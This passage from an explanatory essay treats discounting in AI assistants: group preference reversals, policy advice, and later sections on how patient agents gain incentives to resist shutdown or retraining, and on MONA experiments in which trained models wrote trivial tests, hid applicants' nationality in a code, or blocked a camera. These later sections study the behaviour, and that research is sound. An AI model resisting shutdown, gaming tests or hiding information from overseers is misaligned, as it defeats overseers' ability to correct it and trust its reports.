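The saver could also try to bind herself by telling the assistant in January to refuse if she asks for the money in March. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction from the same person normally replaces an earlier one, so her March request would override the January instruction. This protects people who have changed their minds for good reasons, but it also consistently favours the more impatient of the saver's two choices. Developers' instructions outrank users', so the developer of a savings app could, for example,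 instruct the model to wait 48 hours before releasing any money. If she chose that app in January, she could not remove the delay in March just by asking.

### Serving a group

Suppose two neighbours share a repair fund and ask an assistant to decide for both of them. They can have a simple repair now, which gives each of them 10 units of benefit, or a better one next year, which gives each 14. One neighbour keeps 90 percent of a benefit's value for each year of delay and the other keeps 50 percent. Both are exponential discounters, so neither reverses a choice as time passes. The assistant gives them equal influence by averaging their discount weights.

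| Years from now | Patient neighbour | Impatient neighbour | Average | Average as a share of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 90% |

The simple repair is worth 10 now and the better repair, a year later, is worth 14 × 0.7, or 9.8, so the group takes the simple one. If both repairs are a year further away, the simple one is worth 7 and the better one is worth 14 × 0.53, or 7.42, so the group prefers to wait for the better one. Once that year has passed, the group prefers the simple repair again.

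The outcome reverses because the amount each neighbour stands to gain or lose changes. If they wait from now until next year, the impatient neighbour loses 3 units by her own reckoning and the patient one gains 2.6, so the impatient one prevails. When they evaluate the same wait a year earlier, the impatient neighbour loses only 1.5 units, because she discounts both repairs heavily, while the patient one still gains 2.34 and so prevails.

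In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if members of a group discount at different steady rates, adding up their discounted benefits always makes the group present-biased. The arithmetic is the same as in Weitzman's averaging of uncertain interest rates, except that here the rates differ because people disagree. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), they extended the result, showing that any method of combining members' preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and does not let one member decide everything.

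One response is to use a single rate. If the neighbours agree to keep 70 percent of value for each year of delay, the better repair is always worth 9.8 for every 10 of the simple one, so the ranking of the two never reverses. But a compromise rate can reject a plan that everyone wants. For example, a plan might give each neighbour 48 now, take away 140 next year and return 100 the year after. It is worth 3 to both the impatient neighbour (48 − 70 + 25) and the patient one (48 − 126 + 81), but −1 at the compromise rate (48 − 98 + 49), so the assistant would turn it down. Using one neighbour's rate avoids this, but gives her complete control over every question of timing.

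Voting works well when the choice is between a smaller benefit sooner and a larger one later. Suppose a third neighbour moves in, for whom each year of delay reduces a benefit to 70 percent of its value. She is always in the majority on such choices, so the group is as consistent as she is. With more complicated plans, each plan can lose a vote to another, so no plan beats all the rest. The table shows how much each neighbour values three plans.

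| Plan | Keeps 50% | Keeps 70% | Keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: receive 48 now, pay 140 next year, receive 100 the year after | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| B: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: pay 18 now, receive 25 next year | −5.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

Plan A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. An assistant that ran the votes one pair at a time could decide the winner by choosing the order, so the neighbours would need to set the order themselves.

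The reversal arises because the assistant gives the original two neighbours equal influence again each year. If it instead averaged their weights once, in the first year, and kept the result, the group would stick to its plan. However, by the tenth year the patient neighbour would have about 357 times as much influence as the impatient one, who might reasonably ask why she should keep paying into the fund.

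The simplest solution, where possible, is to give each person a separate answer. If the fund can pay people individually, the impatient neighbour can take her 10 now and the patient one can wait for 14. Most chatbot conversations are about one user's own money or health, so no average rate is needed. Separate answers do not work for a shared roof or a flood barrier, because the group has to make one decision for everyone.

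Some groups may accept the reversals. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory study, about three-quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of others showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. This suggests that people can tolerate the reversals when they are trying to be fair, though it doesn't show that the reversals are wise.

A developer could also average people's discount rates by accident. Companies train models partly on ratings from many people, and people tend to choose more reliably when they have more at stake. If raters like the two neighbours compared answers about money, their combined ratings would favour the simple repair when it was available now and the better repair when both were a year away. A model trained on those ratings could show a present bias that none of the raters had, though this is still a conjecture.

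### Advising on policy and ethics

When a ministry asks for advice, many of the people affected are not there to say which discount rate they prefer. Suppose a health ministry can save either 100 people this year or 300 people in 2126, at the same cost. An adviser could approach the choice in at least four ways.

| Approach | Future lives equal to 100 now | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Official rate: the British Treasury's February 2026 schedule for health | about 360 | save 100 now |
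| Zero pure time preference, with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 111 | save 300 later |
| Even odds that pure time preference should be 0 or 1.5%, with the same extinction risk | 181 | save 300 later |
| No built-in rate | depends on the rate | save 300 later at any rate below 1.1% a year |

The best argument for an official rate is that an accountable government chose it. Civil servants can also check the calculation and compare it with those for other projects. If a ministry's rules require the rate, an assistant that used another one without saying so would be doing the job badly. The main drawback is that a model following official rates adopts everything in them, including terms that have little to do with lives. It would also have changed its advice to American agencies twice in 14 months, mostly because of politics. Official rates are also a poor guide for a philosophy student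 in Nairobi who asks whether future people matter less, since the student has no reason to defer to the Treasury in London.

The strongest ethical argument supports setting pure time preference at zero and stating risk and growth separately, since the date of a life seems irrelevant to its value. Most of the remaining disagreement is then about forecasts, which people can check and revise. However, a developer who builds this approach into a system takes a side on a question that still divides economists. The results also depend heavily on small differences in forecast risk. For a benefit due in 1,000 years, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves a weight of 0.37, while a risk of 0.01 percent leaves 0.90, and nobody can reliably tell these two risks apart.

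A mixture reflects moral uncertainty, or doubt about which ethical view is right. The adviser calculates the weight of a future life under each view, then averages the weights according to how likely she thinks each view is to be correct. This avoids relying on a single view, but the average can never fall below the probability she assigns to a zero discount rate. If she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that later well-being should count in full, she will still give it at least a tenth of the weight of present well-being, however distant it is. That is 50 times the floor that Mogensen suggested. If the future population is large enough, most of her decisions will depend on a view she considers probably false.

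The mixture also needs a common scale for the views, and the choice of scale can change the answer. The table assumes that both views give the same value to a life saved now. If we instead assume that they give the same value to a life saved in 2126, the view with a 1.5 percent rate values a present life at 4.5 future ones, and the average across the views is 2.7. After allowing for extinction, the adviser needs 303 future lives to match 100 present ones. She therefore saves the 100 people this year, although her beliefs and the facts are the same as before.

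An adviser with no built-in rate shows how the answer depends on the rate. For this choice, the ministry needs to know only that the two programmes are equally good at 1.1 percent. Officials can compare that with their own rate, and recent models make few mistakes when given a rate to apply. The main drawback is that people often want an answer, and an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions overnight has nobody to show the results to. The display is also not perfectly neutral, because 1.1 percent looks very low on a scale from 0 to 7 percent but ordinary on a scale from 0 to 2 percent.

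A model's default matters more when many people use the model. Suppose 10,000 officials each misjudge the right discount rate by about one percentage point, in unrelated directions. Their errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about a hundredth of a point. If they all accept one model's default and it is off by a point, the average is off by a point too. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason for Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

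OpenAI addresses this problem by making most defaults easy to change. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points". A model can adjust its tone or style to hints in the conversation, but it should give up defaults such as objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. A discount rate, like objectivity, seems to be a default that should change only on explicit request. If a model lowered its rate because a user sounded worried about the climate, the user would probably never notice, and the new rate could reverse the recommendation.

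OpenAI also writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model trained on this principle could remind a ministry that its rate gives little weight to people in 2126, but it could not secretly use a lower one. Askell and Carlsmith would also rule out the secret rate, because they forbid Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis. They object just as much to deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. So a model that has displayed several rates should still answer if the user then asks which one has the best arguments.

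For an official appraisal, it seems most useful to give both the result at the ministry's rate and the break-even rate. Civil servants get the figure they need, and ministers can see how much the result depends on the rate. An open ethical question has no official rate to start from, so it makes more sense to show the undiscounted numbers first, then the effects of risk and growth, and finally the effects of different rates of pure time preference.

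### Patience and power

In all these cases, the discount rate belongs to the people the model serves. An AI agent, a system that acts by itself over many steps, might also have goals of its own, whether or not its developers intended them. How much the agent discounts later steps affects what it has reason to do now.

Suppose an agent can either earn one point a day forever, or spend ten days gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn two points a day forever. With a discount factor of γ per day, gathering resources is better when 2γ^10 is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.93. An agent with a γ of 0.9 therefore starts earning points immediately, while one with a γ of 0.99 gathers resources first.

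A more patient agent also loses more by being switched off. If an agent earns one point a day, all the days after today are worth γ/(1 − γ) points, which is 9 points if γ is 0.9 and 999 points if γ is 0.999. The agent with the higher γ would give up far more points to prevent a shutdown. It has the same reason to resist retraining toward a different goal, because judged by its present goal, all those later points would be lost.

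Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition in 2021. They considered an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and asked what it would do if someone shuffled the rewards among the states. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of all those after another, then the first action is best under at least as many shuffles as the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it.

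A simple example shows that patience can make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or spend one step without reward on the way to a room where it picks one of three states to stay in. The rewards for shutdown and for the three states are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent enters the room if γ times the best of the three rewards exceeds the reward for shutting down, which has a probability of 0.75γ. The agent therefore avoids shutdown 74 percent of the time with a γ of 0.99, but only 38 percent of the time with a γ of 0.5. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents, with a γ near 1, would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

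Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such arguments show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, power could be useful to nearly every AI agent without any of them being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Avoiding shutdown is also a much more modest aim than taking permanent control of the world.

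He also objects to counting shuffled rewards. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner's reasoning most agents would choose to go there, and developers could easily retire them. But if a clever agent would see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Developers also do not pick rewards by shuffling them, so the choice that is best under most shuffles may be weak evidence about the agents that training produces.

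These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad's reassurance about language models is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused, for sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do after long training on badly specified rewards.

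The arithmetic about patience holds either way, but its effect depends on the agent's goal. A high γ makes an agent care more about the later success of whatever it wants. If it wants to stay within its instructions, patience also gives it more reason to make sure it keeps doing so. OpenAI tries to control the goals directly. It forbids its models to adopt aims such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, and requires a time limit on any task that a model carries out autonomously.

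### Training for short horizons

Another proposal is to make the agent myopic, or short-sighted. An agent that cares only about the current step has no reason to gather resources for later ones. Myopia alone would make the agent useless for long projects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the agent to benefit from foresight without having any incentive to plan ahead for itself.

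Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards of later steps. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training favours the action that maximises

r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to setting γ at 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. The overseer has to give the approval without seeing how the action turned out.

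In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers scored the tests on correctness but not on how demanding they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set where every answer was the same, and then code that passed them easily. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was much better.

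Suppose, for example, that writing correct tests earns 1 point and passing them earns another, and that the model's code always passes trivial tests but passes thorough ones 60 percent of the time. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they earn 2 points in total, while thorough ones average 1.6. In MONA, training on the first step counts only the point for writing the tests, which is the same for both kinds, so slight approval for thorough tests is enough to make training favour them. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise trivial tests as a trick, because the point for passing comes at a later step and doesn't count towards the first.

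Farquhar and colleagues found similar results in two other settings. In one, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. Ordinary training taught it to pass the nationality on in a hidden code. In the other, a simple agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so it could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors. The evidence is limited, since the experiments with language models had only two steps and the researchers designed all three settings to encourage such behavior.

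The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Under MONA, an overseer who thought it was a blunder would have given it little approval, and AlphaGo would not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered to have limited potential for harm, but present it as an option for much more capable ones.

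MONA also does not stop a model from winning approval in a single step by flattering the overseer, or remove long-term aims the model may have picked up elsewhere in training. The overseer's own discounting shapes training through her approval. If she thinks only a year ahead, or gives future people little weight, training will favour actions that look good within a year.

### Keeping to a plan

A short horizon can also fail badly if it moves forward with the agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that always looks two steps ahead waits at the first step because 2/3 is more than 1/2, then waits at the second because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It keeps waiting for the same reason at every step, so it never collects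 a reward.

An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 stops at the third step, where the present value, 0.81 × 3/4, is highest. An agent that considers only the current step takes the 1/2 at once, so it also does reasonably well, and in this case better than an agent with a little foresight.

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which kinds of discounting avoid such trouble. They let the agent use a new set of weights at each age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a number α such that

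d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

A time-consistent agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together as it ages, but it may not change their proportions. Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on the length of the delay. If the weights can depend on the date, many kinds of discounting besides exponential are time-consistent. For example, an agent can give full weight to every reward up to a fixed date and none to any reward after it.

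The loss from changing plans is bounded by an amount that depends on how much the discount weights shift from one age to the next, so a rounding error in γ does little harm. For larger departures, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. The agent with the two-step horizon would then get a reward. If it expects its next self to stop, it waits one step for the 2/3, and if it expects its next self to wait, it stops now for the 1/2. Both patterns are stable, however, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will follow.

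An agent that foresees its own changes of mind may also try to prevent them. Lattimore and Hutter note that it could be worth giving something up to commit itself in advance, as the saver did with her app. That is often sensible for a person, but an AI agent that locked in its present plan might be harder for its developers to correct. This is a reason to prefer consistent discounting even for an agent with harmless goals.

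A fixed end date is consistent, and it removes any reason to hoard resources for use after that date. It is different from a time limit on the agent's actions, like the one OpenAI requires. An agent that must stop on Friday but still cares about next year has a reason to make arrangements before Friday. An agent that gives no weight to anything after Friday has no such reason, but it also has no reason to avoid later harm. If it were running a dam, it would not care whether the dam burst on Saturday, so its developers would have to reward it before Friday based on the dam's condition.
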